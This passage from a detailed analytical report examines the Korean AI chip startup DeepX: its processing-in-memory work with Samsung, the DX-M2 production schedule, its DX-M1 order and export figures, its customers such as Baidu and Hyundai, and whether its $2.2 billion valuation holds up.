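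Its price advantage may be smaller. The large module carries 48 gigabytes of memory, 12 times as much as a DX-M1 module, and memory has become expensive. J.P. Morgan estimates that the price of DRAM, which includes LPDDR5X, will rise by more than 400 per cent between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) report on the chip startup d-Matrix. Even at an assumed $10 a gigabyte, the memory alone would cost $480, about four times the price of a DX-M1 module.

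### Calculating inside the memory

A faster link to the memory would raise the limit but use more power. DeepX is working with Samsung on an alternative called processing-in-memory (PIM), which puts small calculating circuits inside the memory chips.

A DRAM chip consists of separate banks, each of which can fetch data on its own. In a normal read, all the data have to leave through the same narrow set of external connections, so most of the banks' combined speed goes to waste. *Sieve* (2026) puts the internal bandwidth of such chips at up to ten times the external one or more. In Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM, it is eight times as high: 614 gigabytes a second per package, compared with 76.8. According to ServeTheHome, a calculation runs roughly as follows:

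1. The processor sends the layer's inputs to the memory, which copies them into small registers beside every bank.
2. On a special read command, each bank fetches 32 bytes of weights. The circuits next to it multiply them by the inputs and add up the products.
3. When a total is complete, the memory writes it back into the bank.
4. The processor switches the memory to normal mode and reads the totals.

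One of the smaller matrices in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Its weights occupy 8.4 megabytes at 4 bits each, and normally they all travel to the processor for every token. With PIM, only about 20 kilobytes of inputs and results travel.

The circuits in the memory have little computing power. One package delivers 2.4 TOPS with 4-bit weights, just enough to use each weight once as it arrives from the bank. This suits decode, which uses each weight only once per token. An 80-TOPS NPU is far better for prefill, so a device has to divide the work between the memory and the NPU.

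Lee and colleagues explain that this division creates a conflict over how to arrange the model's weights in memory. A processor works best when consecutive weights are spread over many banks, but PIM needs each row of a matrix to sit in a single bank. Some earlier systems kept two copies of the model, one in each arrangement. On the DX-M2's 48-gigabyte module, that would cut the largest possible model from 96 billion parameters to 48 billion. Another option is to keep only the PIM copy and rearrange it during prefill, but earlier work found that this could triple the wait for the first token when the prompt was short.

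*PIM-SHERPA*'s remedy is to rearrange the next layer's weights while the processor is still computing the current layer. This took 48 to 50 per cent less memory than storing two copies of the weights, with little loss of speed. In the paper's model of a Samsung phone, a 16-token prompt keeps the processor busy long enough that the rearranging adds no delay. An NPU like the DX-M2 finishes its arithmetic much sooner, so by the same reasoning it would need a prompt of about 400 tokens. A picture and a few instructions might well be that long, but a short spoken command would not.

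Ordinary PIM memory also can't serve normal reads while it is calculating, according to *CD-PIM*. So the NPU may have to wait, for example when a robot's camera model needs the same memory.

### A simulated gain of 6.7 times

DeepX has simulated Llama 3.1 8B on a DX-M2 with PIM memory. The simulated system generated 6.7 times as many tokens a second as the DX-M2 alone and used 2.7 times the total power. DeepX expects to double the speed if the power stays the same.

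Each token would take about 60 per cent less energy at the higher speed, because the device would use 2.7 times the power to run 6.7 times as fast. But it would get hotter while generating text. ServerNews doesn't give the baseline for the power increase. If it is the large module's 8.5 watts, the total is about 23 watts, which is difficult to cool in a small sealed machine, so the twofold gain is more relevant to many of DeepX's customers.

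Samsung has measured its memory on real chips. In August 2026, it showed at Hot Chips, a processor conference, that PIM tripled the speed of Llama 3.1 8B on its test chip, from 27.0 to 81.3 tokens a second. The time for the whole run fell by less, from 12.3 seconds to 5.4. These figures are consistent with an answer of about 280 tokens, plus 2 seconds of other work that PIM didn't speed up.

Samsung's result is less than half of DeepX's simulated gain for the same model and kind of memory. A likely reason is that PIM accelerates only part of the work. If PIM makes that part eight times as fast, the part must have taken 76 per cent of the original time to give an overall gain of 3 times, and 97 per cent to give a gain of 6.7 times. DeepX's design may spend less time on everything else, but 97 per cent leaves only 3 per cent of the original time for moving results, switching the memory between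 modes and running the steps that PIM can't do.

Samsung's own forecasts also fell once it tested hardware. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 4nm GAIA Could Mark First PIM Commercialization in AI PCs* (2026) reports that Samsung had earlier claimed a gain of up to 6.2 times, based on simulations. That figure covered only the matrix calculations, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3 times for a whole model, which is the gain a customer would notice.

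Even the measured result is preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the model's output with PIM differed from its output without it, and that Samsung is still working on the accuracy. The test used a context of only 320 tokens, so the key-value cache was tiny. Samsung expects peak power to be much higher than with ordinary memory but overall consumption to be lower. That is consistent with DeepX's 2.7-fold increase if "overall consumption" means the energy for the whole job, which takes less time.

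DeepX has worked with Samsung's memory division for a year and a half and is testing samples of its PIM memory. *ИИ-ускоритель от DeepX обещает запускать модели на 100 млрд параметров* reports that DeepX's compiler for dividing work between the NPU and the memory is a prototype that runs on a simulation. *LP5X-PIM Sim* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Samsung's own simulator, which the company supplies to developers. Samsung's PIM memory works with a conventional memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes, so DeepX may be able to add it without redesigning the DX-M2.

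Only Samsung sells this kind of memory for now, which gives it a lot of power over the price. An industry standard for the next generation, LPDDR6-PIM, is almost complete and could bring in other suppliers. DeepX plans to use it in the DX-M3. The DX-M2 can succeed without PIM, since its planned modules all list ordinary LPDDR5X and it doesn't need PIM to reach the claimed 10 to 30 tokens a second.

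### From tape-out to volume production

The Korea Times gives DeepX's schedule for the DX-M2:

- **Early November 2026:** tape-out
- **March 2027:** first silicon, meaning the first physical chips
- **Second quarter of 2027:** samples for customers to evaluate
- **Fourth quarter of 2027:** first production shipments
- **2028:** full production

The cost of more than $100 million includes checking the chip's performance and preparing it for production, according to Bloomberg's report in The Korea Herald. EconoTimes' *DeepX Advances Samsung 2-Nanometer AI Chip Toward 2027 Shipments* (2026) points out that the figure comes from Bloomberg, not from DeepX's announcement. It is about half of what DeepX had secured in its Series D by September.

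The DX-M2's schedule has already slipped. In 2025 DeepX told Flaherty that it would have samples in August 2026, and its agreement with Samsung set a target of mass production in 2027. DeepX planned to make prototypes in the first half of 2026 on a multi-project wafer, which carries designs from several customers who share the cost. Samsung postponed that run by about six months. Electrek's *Tesla AI6 chip delayed ~6 months as Samsung 2nm production slips* attributes the delay to Samsung's production line, while GMT8 Press' *The news says that Tesla delayed the multi-project wafer testing* (2026) attributes it to Tesla, whose AI6 chip was due on the same run.

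The run was originally due in April, so the new date would have been around October, just before DeepX's tape-out. The first DX-M2s may therefore come from that shared wafer. If so, DeepX would still need its own full set of masks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon, before it could mass-produce the chip.

Design errors are the most familiar risk after tape-out. Engineers simulate a chip for months, but some faults appear only in silicon. Software can work around many of them, but a serious one requires new masks and another production run, which takes about four months if the interval from November to March is typical. If DeepX found such a fault in May 2027 and needed two months to correct it, the new chips would arrive in November. They would still need testing, so the first shipments would probably move to 2028.

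The chip may also work but miss its targets. If it needs a slightly higher voltage than planned to run at full speed, it will draw more than 5 watts, and DeepX will have to choose between the speed and the power it has advertised.

Smaller chips tend to have a higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple model, yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. With an assumed 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 78 per cent of chips with an area of half a square centimetre would work, but only 5 per cent of chips with an area of six square centimetres. DeepX hasn't published the DX-M2's size, but a 5-watt chip is probably small, so defects on a new process would ruin a much smaller share of DX-M2s than of large chips. The DX-M1 has a yield of about 90 per cent, but it uses the mature 5-nanometre process, so the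 DX-M2's yield will probably start lower.

Samsung's 2-nanometre process works in a commercial phone processor, described in TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones* (2026), though Samsung designed that chip itself and could accept a poor yield more easily than a startup could. Tesla's large order for AI6 chips is weaker evidence. Hutcheson (2025), in *Samsung and Tesla’s $16.5B Deal*, argued that the order showed demand for Samsung's capacity, not that the company had solved its manufacturing problems.

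DeepX also has to finish the software. Its current compiler needs a fixed input size, which works for camera images but not for a conversation, where the input grows with every token. Customers who receive samples in the second quarter of 2027 won't be able to evaluate much unless they get working tools for language models at the same time.

Samsung has good reasons to help. Its foundry business was losing around 1 trillion won a quarter in early 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Tesla AI5 milestone boosts Samsung's foundry hopes*, and it needs customers for the new process. It can also sell chip manufacturing and memory as a package, as Money Today's *Too Expensive HBM"... Samsung Targets AI Niche Market with Low-Power DRAM* (2026) notes. But a startup's order is tiny next to Tesla's, which is worth about 23 trillion won, and Samsung would probably serve Tesla first if capacity ran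 short.

Samsung, which makes DeepX's chips and supplies its memory, may also become a competitor. DeepX is aiming the DX-M2 at PCs as well as robots, and Samsung is developing an AI chip for PCs called GAIA, according to TrendForce. GAIA is likely to use processing-in-memory (PIM), and Samsung has reportedly given prototypes to Lenovo and HP. Mass production could begin in 2027.

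## From trial customers to orders and revenue

Customers can't buy the DX-M2 before late 2027, so until then DeepX's chip sales depend on the DX-M1. The company regularly announces its number of purchase orders for that chip. These are customers' commitments to buy a stated quantity, and DeepX can count them as revenue only after delivering the goods. By October 2026 it had 88 orders worth about $13.3 million, though export figures suggest it had delivered only a small part of them by mid-2026.

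### From a sample to a repeat order

Suppose that a company makes inspection cameras for car factories and is thinking of using the DX-M1. It would normally go through these stages:

1. **Evaluation:** Engineers plug a sample module into a computer, convert their own model and check its speed and accuracy.
2. **Proof of concept:** They put the module in a trial camera and have it look for scratches on real car doors, next to the existing system.
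3. **Prototype:** They design the final circuit board and case, check for overheating and electrical interference, and apply for safety certificates.
4. **First purchase order:** The company buys enough chips for a pilot run, perhaps a few hundred.
5. **Delivery:** DeepX ships the chips and books the revenue.
6. **Repeat order:** If the cameras work well in the factories, the company orders chips in larger numbers.

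Moving from the start of a proof of concept to full production typically takes 9 to 18 months, according to DIGITIMES's *DEEPX Speeds Physical AI Commercialization* (2026), which draws on company material. Industrial buyers have good reasons to move slowly. A faulty inspection camera can stop a production line, and a car factory may insist on its own trial before it accepts a new model. The camera may also stay in service for ten years, so the camera maker needs to know that a young chip supplier will still be selling chips and updating software by then.

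DeepX tried to get through much of this wait before it had a finished product. It sent out prototype chips made on shared wafers, and DEEPX (2025) announced that customers had made more than 300 requests to test them by March 2025. The company later gave figures of about 350 firms in these trials over roughly a year, or more than 400 over two to three years.

The early trials probably explain why orders picked up within months of mass production. Some companies have ordered more than once, so the 88 orders came from fewer than 88 companies, which means fewer than 22 per cent of the 400 trial customers have ordered. More of them may still buy, but a large number of trials is a poor predictor of sales.

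Repeat orders are better evidence because the customer has already used the chip. Some early customers placed follow-up orders after delivery, according to 머니투데이's *Expanding the Territory of Domestic NPUs"... DeepX Records 77 Global Orders*. DeepX has not published the number or size of those orders.

### Distributors and module makers

Thousands of companies make robots and factory machines, and many need only a few hundred chips a year. DeepX is too small to serve them all directly, so it has signed up 27 distributors, including Avnet, WPG and Digital China. A distributor buys chips in bulk, keeps them in stock and resells them in smaller lots, often with technical help. DigiKey sells single modules online, which suits engineers who are still evaluating them. DIGITIMES reported that Avnet's European arm had found more than 30 prospective customers.

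Distributors also make the order count harder to interpret. A distributor's order for 5,000 chips would be a real order, but the chips may sit in a warehouse for months before anyone builds them into a machine. DeepX doesn't disclose how many of its orders came from distributors rather than from companies that make products.

More than 50 hardware companies turn the chip into parts that are easier to use. One is AAEON, a Taiwanese subsidiary of ASUS that makes industrial computers. In June 2026 it signed a three-year agreement with DeepX (Semicon Leaders Asia, *DEEPX and AAEON Sign Three-Year Deal to Scale Edge AI Products*, 2026). DeepX supplies the chips, compiler and other software. AAEON designs the hardware, from M.2 modules and plug-in cards to complete computers, and adapts it to each industry.

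This could let a factory that already uses AAEON's computers skip most of the third stage, because it can order a similar computer with a DX-M1 inside and AAEON has already designed and tested the board. The first advance orders for AAEON hardware with DeepX chips came right after the products were certified in December 2025. But the published terms include no minimum quantity, so it isn't clear that AAEON has to buy any particular number of chips.

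### Eighty-eight orders

The table combines several company announcements. 머니투데이 gives the counts up to July, ZDNet Korea gives the April total, and The Korea Times gives the October total. The last column is the total value divided by the number of orders.

| Date | Cumulative orders | Total value | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | 2 | – | – |
| End of December 2025 | 6 | – | – |
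| End of March 2026 | 29 | – | – |
| 14 April 2026 | 30 | $6.1 million | $203,000 |
| End of May 2026 | 56 | – | – |
| End of July 2026 | 77 | Over $13 million | $169,000 |
| 14 October 2026 | 88 | About $13.3 million | $151,000 |

An average of about $150,000 is small for a chip company. It would buy about 1,300 modules at DigiKey's price of $117 each. Customers who order in bulk or buy the bare chip presumably pay less per unit, so the same amount would buy more.

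New orders slowed in the autumn. DeepX added 27 in April and May, 21 in June and July, and only 11 in the next eleven weeks. Their value fell much more steeply. The 47 orders between mid-April and the end of July added about $6.9 million, an average of $147,000 each, while the last 11 added about $0.3 million, an average of $27,000 each.

Rounding can't explain much of this. "Over $13 million" suggests that the July total was at least $13.0 million, and if it was $13.2 million, the last 11 orders averaged only about $9,000. Even if DeepX had rounded the July total up from $12.8 million, those orders would average $45,000, less than a third of the usual size.

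The true increase is probably even smaller because the two totals were converted at different exchange rates. 머니투데이 converted the July total at about 1,410 won to the dollar, and 권 converted the October total at about 1,350. If a third of the July orders were priced in won, the stronger won alone would have raised their dollar value by almost $0.2 million, more than half of the reported increase.

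The most likely explanation is that most of the new orders were small first orders. At $117 a module, $27,000 buys about 230 modules, a sensible number for a pilot run. These orders would be good news if the customers later reorder in volume. DeepX may also subtract cancelled or reduced orders from the total, which would hide some of the new business, but it has not mentioned this in its announcements.

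The newest count is the mid-October total of 88, which *딥엑스, 국내 NPU 기업 최초 '200만불 수출의 탑' 수상* (전, 2026) repeated on 4 December.

### Where the published numbers disagree

In March 2026, DeepX told Dong-A Ilbo that it had received two orders between August and December 2025. The order series it published in August 2026 shows six by the end of 2025. DeepX may have reclassified some early orders, perhaps for samples or development kits, but it has not explained the difference, which hardly affects the later totals.

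The figures for May also differ. The Asia Business Daily reported 48 orders on 29 May, while the later series has 56 at the end of the month. The newspaper describes the 48 as the total after eight months of production, so it probably dates from the end of April.

The same article reports orders of more than 10 billion won in the first quarter of 2026. That conflicts with the April briefing, where DeepX put all its orders to date at $6.1 million, or about 9 billion won. The larger figure may include non-chip orders, such as paid development work. Either way, adding it to the totals in the table would be a mistake.

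*DEEPX's Domestic NPU Secures 77 Global Orders* (Choi, 2026) converts $13 million to "about 1.8 billion won", but the correct figure is about 18 billion won.

Reports also differ on when mass production began. Most, including those by The Korea Times and Dong-A Ilbo, give August 2025, but Financial News gives the end of 2025. The same article counts 48 orders within eight months of the start, which fits August much better. Eight months from the end of 2025 would be August 2026, when DeepX already had 77 orders.

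### Exports and the overseas share

DeepX's export figures are a useful check on its order book because they measure goods that have left the country. The company exported about $2.33 million of goods between July 2025 and June 2026, six times as much as in the previous twelve months, according to 전. The figures come from an award that Korea gives to companies whose exports pass a set threshold, in this case $2 million.

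Overseas customers accounted for more than 70 per cent of orders by September, Financial News reported. If that share applies to the value of the orders, customers abroad had ordered about $9 million worth by the end of July. DeepX had exported roughly a quarter of that amount by the end of June. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the company couldn't have shipped July's orders in June. Some chips may also go to Korean module makers, who then export them under their own names. But most of the orders were probably still undelivered in the middle of 2026.

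The table shows where the exports went. The dollar amounts are the shares multiplied by the total.

| Destination | Share, July 2025 to June 2026 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| China and Hong Kong | 45.4% | $1.06 million |
| United States | 19.0% | $0.44 million |
| Belgium | 15.9% | $0.37 million |
| Singapore | 8.7% | $0.20 million |
| Elsewhere | 11.0% | $0.26 million |

A year earlier, China and Hong Kong took 79.6 per cent. DeepX rightly describes the change as diversification, but sales to China still more than tripled, from about $0.31 million. Sales to other countries grew faster. Belgium and Singapore may rank where they do partly because distributors have warehouses there, in which case machines containing the chips could end up almost anywhere.

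### Baidu and other Chinese customers

The largest order that DeepX has described in any detail comes from Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. ZDNet Korea reported from the April briefing that Baidu ordered a first batch of 30,000 units for a text-recognition project, which turns pictures of documents into searchable text. 머니투데이 mentions text-recognition servers among the products that use DeepX's chips, along with a second Baidu project in machine vision.

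The price Baidu paid is unknown, but if its order is included in the $6.1 million in orders that DeepX had in April, it must make up a large part of that total. At $50 each, the price DeepX planned for the DX-M1 in 2023, 30,000 units would cost $1.5 million, or about a quarter of the total. At $100 each, they would make up about half, and the other 29 orders would average only about $107,000.

DeepX probably hadn't delivered all 30,000 units to Baidu by the end of June. Its exports to China and Hong Kong over the preceding year totaled $1.06 million, which would be at most about $35 per unit if the full order had been included. Either Baidu pays a very low price, much of the order was still outstanding, or some of the chips were shipped by another route.

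Lenovo, the computer maker, is a less certain customer. *딥엑스, NPU 양산 1년 만에 글로벌 77건 구매 수주* (진, 2026) reports that DeepX is supplying its chips to Baidu and Lenovo. 머니투데이 mentions only server projects under way with companies such as Lenovo, which could mean anything from a trial to regular purchases.

### The 2026 sales target

DeepX had sales of 3.3 billion won (about $2.3 million) in 2025. Its finance chief, Cho Young, set a 2026 sales target of about $40 million (about 60 billion won), including $25 million from products, The Korea Herald reported in April. The full target is about 18 times the 2025 figure.

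The product part of the target looks out of reach. Even if DeepX delivers all 88 orders by the end of December, and none of those deliveries took place in 2025, its product sales would be $13.3 million, or 53 per cent of the target. To reach the target, it would have to win and deliver another $11.7 million of orders in the last eleven weeks of the year, almost as much as it had won in the fourteen months since production began.

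Actual deliveries suggest a larger shortfall. 머니투데이 puts the overseas share of cumulative sales at more than half, and The Asia Business Daily puts it at more than 67 per cent. If exports of $2.33 million made up between half and two-thirds of DeepX's sales, its total sales in the year to June 2026 were $3.5 million to $4.7 million. The company would then need at least $35 million in sales in the second half of 2026 to reach its target.

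The other $15 million was supposed to come from something other than products, but neither The Korea Herald nor ZDNet Korea explains what. DeepX could plausibly license its NPU design to another chipmaker, as Kim once proposed for cars, or charge a customer for developing a custom system. It could also sell software or technical support, but with so few chips in the field, it is unlikely to earn millions of dollars that way.

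Some of DeepX's 2025 revenue probably came from such work or from samples, because the company had at most six orders for the DX-M1 that year. But $15 million is more than six times its total sales in 2025. A single large licence could bring in that much, though investors would still want to know whether the buyer would pay again the following year.

### Hyundai's delivery robot

Hyundai is the customer DeepX mentions most often. It is also a shareholder, so its choice of DeepX's chip is somewhat weaker evidence than a purchase by a company with no stake.

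DeepX and Hyundai and Kia's Robotics LAB, which develops the group's service robots, tested various robot algorithms on DeepX's NPU for about a year before signing a memorandum of understanding on 24 March 2023, according to DEEPX (2023). Such a memorandum sets out a plan to work together and usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy. The lab was to provide AI models and training data. DeepX was to provide sample chips and the hardware to connect them to a robot, KED Global reported.

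In June 2024, Hyundai began field tests at Factorial Seongsu, a building in eastern Seoul. It put a controller with DeepX's chip into its DAL-e Delivery robot and its Facey face-recognition system to test their performance and stability in everyday use, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai unveils AI chips for robots at CES* (2026). According to Financial News, an earlier GPU-based design had heat and power problems, which the DeepX chip solved by using less than 5 watts.

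By December 2025 the controller had reached "the commercial validation stage", according to a company release carried by The Auto Channel (*Hyundai Motor, Kia's Robotics LAB and DEEPX Begin Commercialization*, 2025). Mass production had not yet begun.

A month later, at CES 2026, Hyundai presented the result under the name Edge Brain. Accounts differ on whether mass production had begun. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced the "start of mass production". Cho (2026), in *Hyundai Motor completes development on on-device AI-powered chip*, reported that development was complete and the chip was ready for mass production. The Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Begins Mass Production Of On-Device AI Chip ‘Edge Brain’* (2026) mentions mass production in its headline, but its text describes Facey as under development and the delivery robot as at the demonstration stage.

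Edge Brain is probably a DX-M1 running Hyundai's software, which would make these accounts easier to reconcile. DeepX was already mass-producing the chip, but Hyundai had not yet mass-produced a robot that used it.

The robots have taken longer. In March, ZDNet Korea's *딥엑스, 양산 7개월 만에 8개국·27건 구매 주문 확보* (2026) reported that a service-robot platform with DeepX's chip would enter mass production in the second half of the year. In early November, Kim was still saying that Hyundai would install the chip in commercial robots due out this year, according to 권.

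Two Hyundai robots came into wider use in the meantime. Since May, DAL-e Delivery robots have carried up to 16 cups at a time from the café at the group's Seoul headquarters to the upper floors, where they recognise the customer's face, 머니투데이 reported. In September, Hyundai began selling MobED, a four-wheeled robot platform, to businesses, according to *현대차그룹, '모베드' 판매 개시…시속 10㎞로 200㎜ 장애물 넘는다* (김, 2026). DeepX has worked with Hyundai on AI for both robots, but neither report names the chip supplier.

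| Hyundai product | Status in early December 2026 | DeepX chip inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Facey and DAL-e Delivery at Factorial Seongsu | Field tests since June 2024 | Yes |
| DAL-e Delivery at the Seoul headquarters | At work since May 2026 | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| MobED | On sale since September 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Commercial robots due in 2026 | No confirmed launch with the chip | DX-M1 planned |
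| Robot computer for large AI models | In development | DX-M2 planned |

The last row refers to an April 2026 agreement. DeepX and the Robotics LAB plan to develop a computer that would run vision-language-action models inside the robot, with the DX-M2 as its main chip. The work covers the chip's architecture, the surrounding hardware, and software libraries for robots, according to DEEPX (2026). The announcement gives no launch date or quantity.

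Neither company has disclosed how many chips Hyundai has ordered. The Korea Herald reported in January that future sites include hospitals and hotels, and that planned capacity is 30,000 robots a year by 2030. If each of those robots carried one DX-M1 module at today's price, DeepX would earn about $3.5 million a year, so for now Hyundai is more valuable as a reference for other customers than as a source of revenue.

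### Easier access to Korean public buyers

In August 2026, Korea's science ministry designated the DX-M1 and DX-H1 as innovative products, a status meant to help the results of public research find their first government customers. ZDNet Korea reported that public bodies can buy these products without a competitive tender, in a process that takes 10 days or less instead of 60. Officials who buy them are not liable for losses unless they act deliberately or with gross negligence. The status lasts three years, and the ministry can extend it to six.

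The protection for officials may be the most useful part. A city employee who buys a startup's chip could get into trouble if it fails, which is much less likely to happen with a chip from Nvidia.

But the designation doesn't commit anyone to buy, and DeepX shares the scheme with many others. Korea designated 297 innovative products in the first half of 2026, and public bodies bought 476.9 billion won worth of products under the scheme, according to 이 (2026), in *국민 체감형 80개 혁신제품, 공공시장 첫걸음*. Divided among the newly designated products alone, that would average 1.6 billion won each, or a little over $1 million. The real average is lower because products from earlier years also sell through the scheme.

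DeepX already has one public project, supplying NPUs for a Defence Ministry trial of AI surveillance at air force bases. In city surveillance it may compete with Rebellions, whose data-centre chips received the same designation on the same day. Rebellions has begun delivering servers that analyse CCTV footage to Ulsan and to South Gyeongsang's provincial government. A city that sends all its video to a central server has less need for a chip in or near each camera, so the two companies could compete for the same budgets even though their chips are very different.

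## What the price requires

DeepX's valuation of 3.14 trillion won is about 950 times its 2025 sales of 3.3 billion won, and about 52 times the 60 billion won it hoped to sell in 2026. Both multiples are far above what stock markets normally pay for a chip company, but they are of little use in judging a business that has only just begun selling. DeepX had at most six orders for the DX-M1 in 2025. One more order worth $2.3 million, delivered that year, would have doubled its sales and cut the multiple of 2025 sales to about 475 without much changing its prospects.

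The 2026 target is an unreliable basis too. In April DeepX also gave a range of about 20 billion to 100 billion won and said the figure wasn't final because this was its first year of mass production, Dong-A Ilbo reported. That range puts the multiple between 31 and 157. All 88 orders announced by October total about 18 billion won, so DeepX would have to deliver all of them and a little more to reach the bottom of the range.

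A useful way to judge DeepX's $2.2 billion valuation is to ask how much the company would have to sell in a few years for buyers of its shares to do well.

### Working back from the price

Suppose that an investor wants to earn 30 per cent a year and plans to sell after four years, in 2030. The required sales are

annual sales = price today × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ multiple

where r is the yearly return, n is the number of years, and the multiple is how many times its annual sales the company is worth at the end. Four years at 30 per cent multiply the price by 2.86, so DeepX would have to be worth about 9 trillion won. If buyers in 2030 pay ten times sales, it needs annual sales of about 900 billion won, or $625 million at the August exchange rate.

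Much of the 30 per cent annual return covers the risk of failure. An investor who would accept an average of 10 per cent a year, but sees an even chance of losing everything, needs the price to rise 2.93-fold over four years if the company succeeds. That is almost the same as the 2.86-fold rise produced by a return of 30 per cent a year.

Valuing DeepX at ten times its sales is an assumption, and a fairly generous one for a hardware company. If DeepX kept a quarter of its sales as profit, that price would be 40 times profit, which buyers pay only when they expect fast growth to continue.

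The table shows what happens with other assumptions. The last column uses the DX-M1 module's price of $117.

| Return wanted per year | Multiple of sales in 2030 | Value needed | Annual sales needed | Modules a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 8.97 trillion won | 897 billion won ($625 million) | 5.3 million |
| 30% | 5 | 8.97 trillion won | 1,794 billion won ($1,250 million) | 10.7 million |
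| 15% | 10 | 5.49 trillion won | 549 billion won ($383 million) | 3.3 million |
| 15% | 5 | 5.49 trillion won | 1,098 billion won ($765 million) | 6.5 million |
| None | 10 | 3.14 trillion won | 314 billion won ($219 million) | 1.9 million |

DeepX would need fewer sales to satisfy an investor who wants a lower return, but more if that investor also assumes a lower multiple. The multiple has the larger effect here, so DeepX would need more sales if both were low than if both were high. Just to hold its August 2026 valuation in 2030, it would have to sell nearly 2 million modules a year.

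The module counts are probably too low. In late 2025, DigiKey listed one module at $146.63 and 25 at $120.91 each, and a customer buying 100,000 will expect a much bigger discount. The distributor also keeps part of the price. At $50, the price DeepX planned for the chip in 2023, sales of $625 million would take 12.5 million chips a year. Later chips may not raise the average price much, because DeepX hopes to sell even the third-generation DX-M3 for less than $100, according to Dong-A Ilbo.

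The growth this requires depends on DeepX's sales in 2026. Sales would have to double every year for four years if they start from 60 billion won, or grow 2.6-fold every year if they start from 20 billion. Young chip companies have grown that fast, but seldom for four years in a row.

New shares raise the requirement further, because investors earn their return on each share, not on the company as a whole. In the earlier example, a Series D share cost 100,000 won, so it must be worth about 286,000 won in 2030. If DeepX completes its 600 billion won round, it will have 34.5 million of these hypothetical shares, and the company must be worth 9.9 trillion won. If it then issues 20 per cent more shares for a stock market listing and staff options, the company must be worth 11.8 trillion won, which requires sales of almost 1.2 trillion won, or about 7 million modules, a year.

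Selling shares also brings in cash, and any cash left in 2030 counts towards the company's value. But a chip designer raises money to spend it, and the DX-M2 alone is costing more than $100 million.

### Who could buy five million modules

Even Hyundai, the obvious candidate, would contribute very little through its robots. It plans to build 30,000 a year by 2028, according to Jin, or by 2030, according to an earlier report. One DeepX module in each would bring in only $3.5 million, or 0.6 per cent of the $625 million. For the robots to bring in the whole amount, each would have to contain almost $21,000 worth of DeepX's chips.

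It isn't even certain that those robots will use DeepX's chips. Jin mentions the planned factory together with Atlas, Hyundai's humanoid robot, and Kim did not say which robots would get the DX-M2. DeepX's known work with Hyundai concerns two smaller machines. Hyundai's Robotics LAB planned to start mass-producing the MobED platform and the DAL-e delivery robot with a chip based on the DX-M1 in 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *온디바이스 AI 반도체로 기존 질서 바꾼다…애플 출신이 세운 K-팹리스의 이유 있는 야심*. (The writer is a journalist, not DeepX's founder.)

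Sales to other robot makers would not close the gap soon. Factories worldwide installed roughly 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If each had carried a DX-M1, DeepX would have sold a tenth of the chips it needs to sell.

The same January article reported that about 150 companies had finished testing the DX-M1 and were planning products for the next one to two years. If all 150 went ahead, each would have to buy about $4.2 million worth of chips a year, or 36,000 modules, to support the valuation. Only Baidu is known to have ordered on that scale. ZDNet Korea put Baidu's first batch at 30,000 units, while Dong-A Ilbo reported more than 40,000. The average order so far is about $150,000.

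So DeepX needs products that sell in the millions, and three kinds come up most often.

**Cameras** exist in large enough numbers. The research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021. If cameras last about seven years, customers buy at least 140 million a year. But a $117 module is too expensive for a $60 camera. In 2023 DeepX planned to charge $10 for its single-camera chip. At that price it would need to sell 62 million a year, over 40 per cent of the market by this rough estimate. A module that serves several cameras from one recorder can cost more, but the market would need fewer of them.

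**Industrial computers** suit the DX-M1 best, for the same reasons an add-on is attractive in a factory PC. But manufacturers sell far fewer industrial computers than cameras or PCs, and those sales are split among many models.

**AI PCs** are potentially the largest opportunity. PC makers have shipped more than 200 million machines a year for over a decade, according to the research firms IDC and Gartner. But the newest processors from Intel, AMD and Qualcomm already include an NPU, so a PC maker has no reason to add a DX-M1. A DX-M2 could be worth adding if it ran language models too large for the built-in NPU. If the large module sold for $600, including $480 for memory, DeepX would reach $625 million in sales with about a million modules, enough for 0.5% of the PCs sold each year. But $500 million of that would go to the memory maker, and investors would be unlikely to pay ten times sales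 for a company that passes on four-fifths of its revenue.

No single market seems likely to be enough, but a combination might be. For example, DeepX could bring in $634 million by selling 2 million DX-M1 modules for industrial computers and servers ($234 million), 10 million camera chips at $10 each ($100 million) and 500,000 DX-M2 modules at $600 each ($300 million). DeepX would then be a substantial supplier in three markets at once, and nearly half its revenue would come from the DX-M2, a chip that Samsung has yet to deliver.

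### What investors pay for other AI chip startups

Investors may have judged DeepX's price partly by the valuations of similar companies. The best-known Korean examples are Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which both make chips for data centres. Reuters reported that Rebellions raised $400 million in March 2026 at a valuation of about $2.34 billion. In October, FuriosaAI announced a $620 million round at about $2.9 billion post-money.

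Hailo, which makes chips for devices, is DeepX's closest rival. In April 2024 it raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, according to Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* (2026). Two years later it tentatively agreed to merge, at a valuation of less than $500 million, with a SPAC, a listed shell company set up to buy a private one. The merger stalled, and in June 2026 Hailo laid off half its staff.

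In July, sources told Globes that an American chipmaker was about to buy Hailo for tens of millions of dollars and that Hailo's shareholders expected to write off their investment (*US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo*, 2026). The buyer, Microchip Technology, did not disclose the price but said it did not expect the purchase to materially affect its financial results.

The table converts each valuation at the exchange rate on its date, because the won strengthened from about 1,511 per dollar in March to about 1,323 in October.

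| Company | Chips for | Date | Valuation | In won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepX | Devices | August 2026 | $2.2 billion | 3.14 trillion |
| Hailo | Devices | July 2026 | Tens of millions of dollars (sale) | Under 0.15 trillion |
| Rebellions | Data centres | March 2026 | $2.34 billion | 3.54 trillion |
| FuriosaAI | Data centres | October 2026 | $2.9 billion | 3.84 trillion |

FuriosaAI's valuation is 32 per cent above DeepX's in dollars but only 22 per cent above in won. SiMa.ai, which also makes chips for devices, has a reported valuation of $1.45 billion, about two-thirds of DeepX's.

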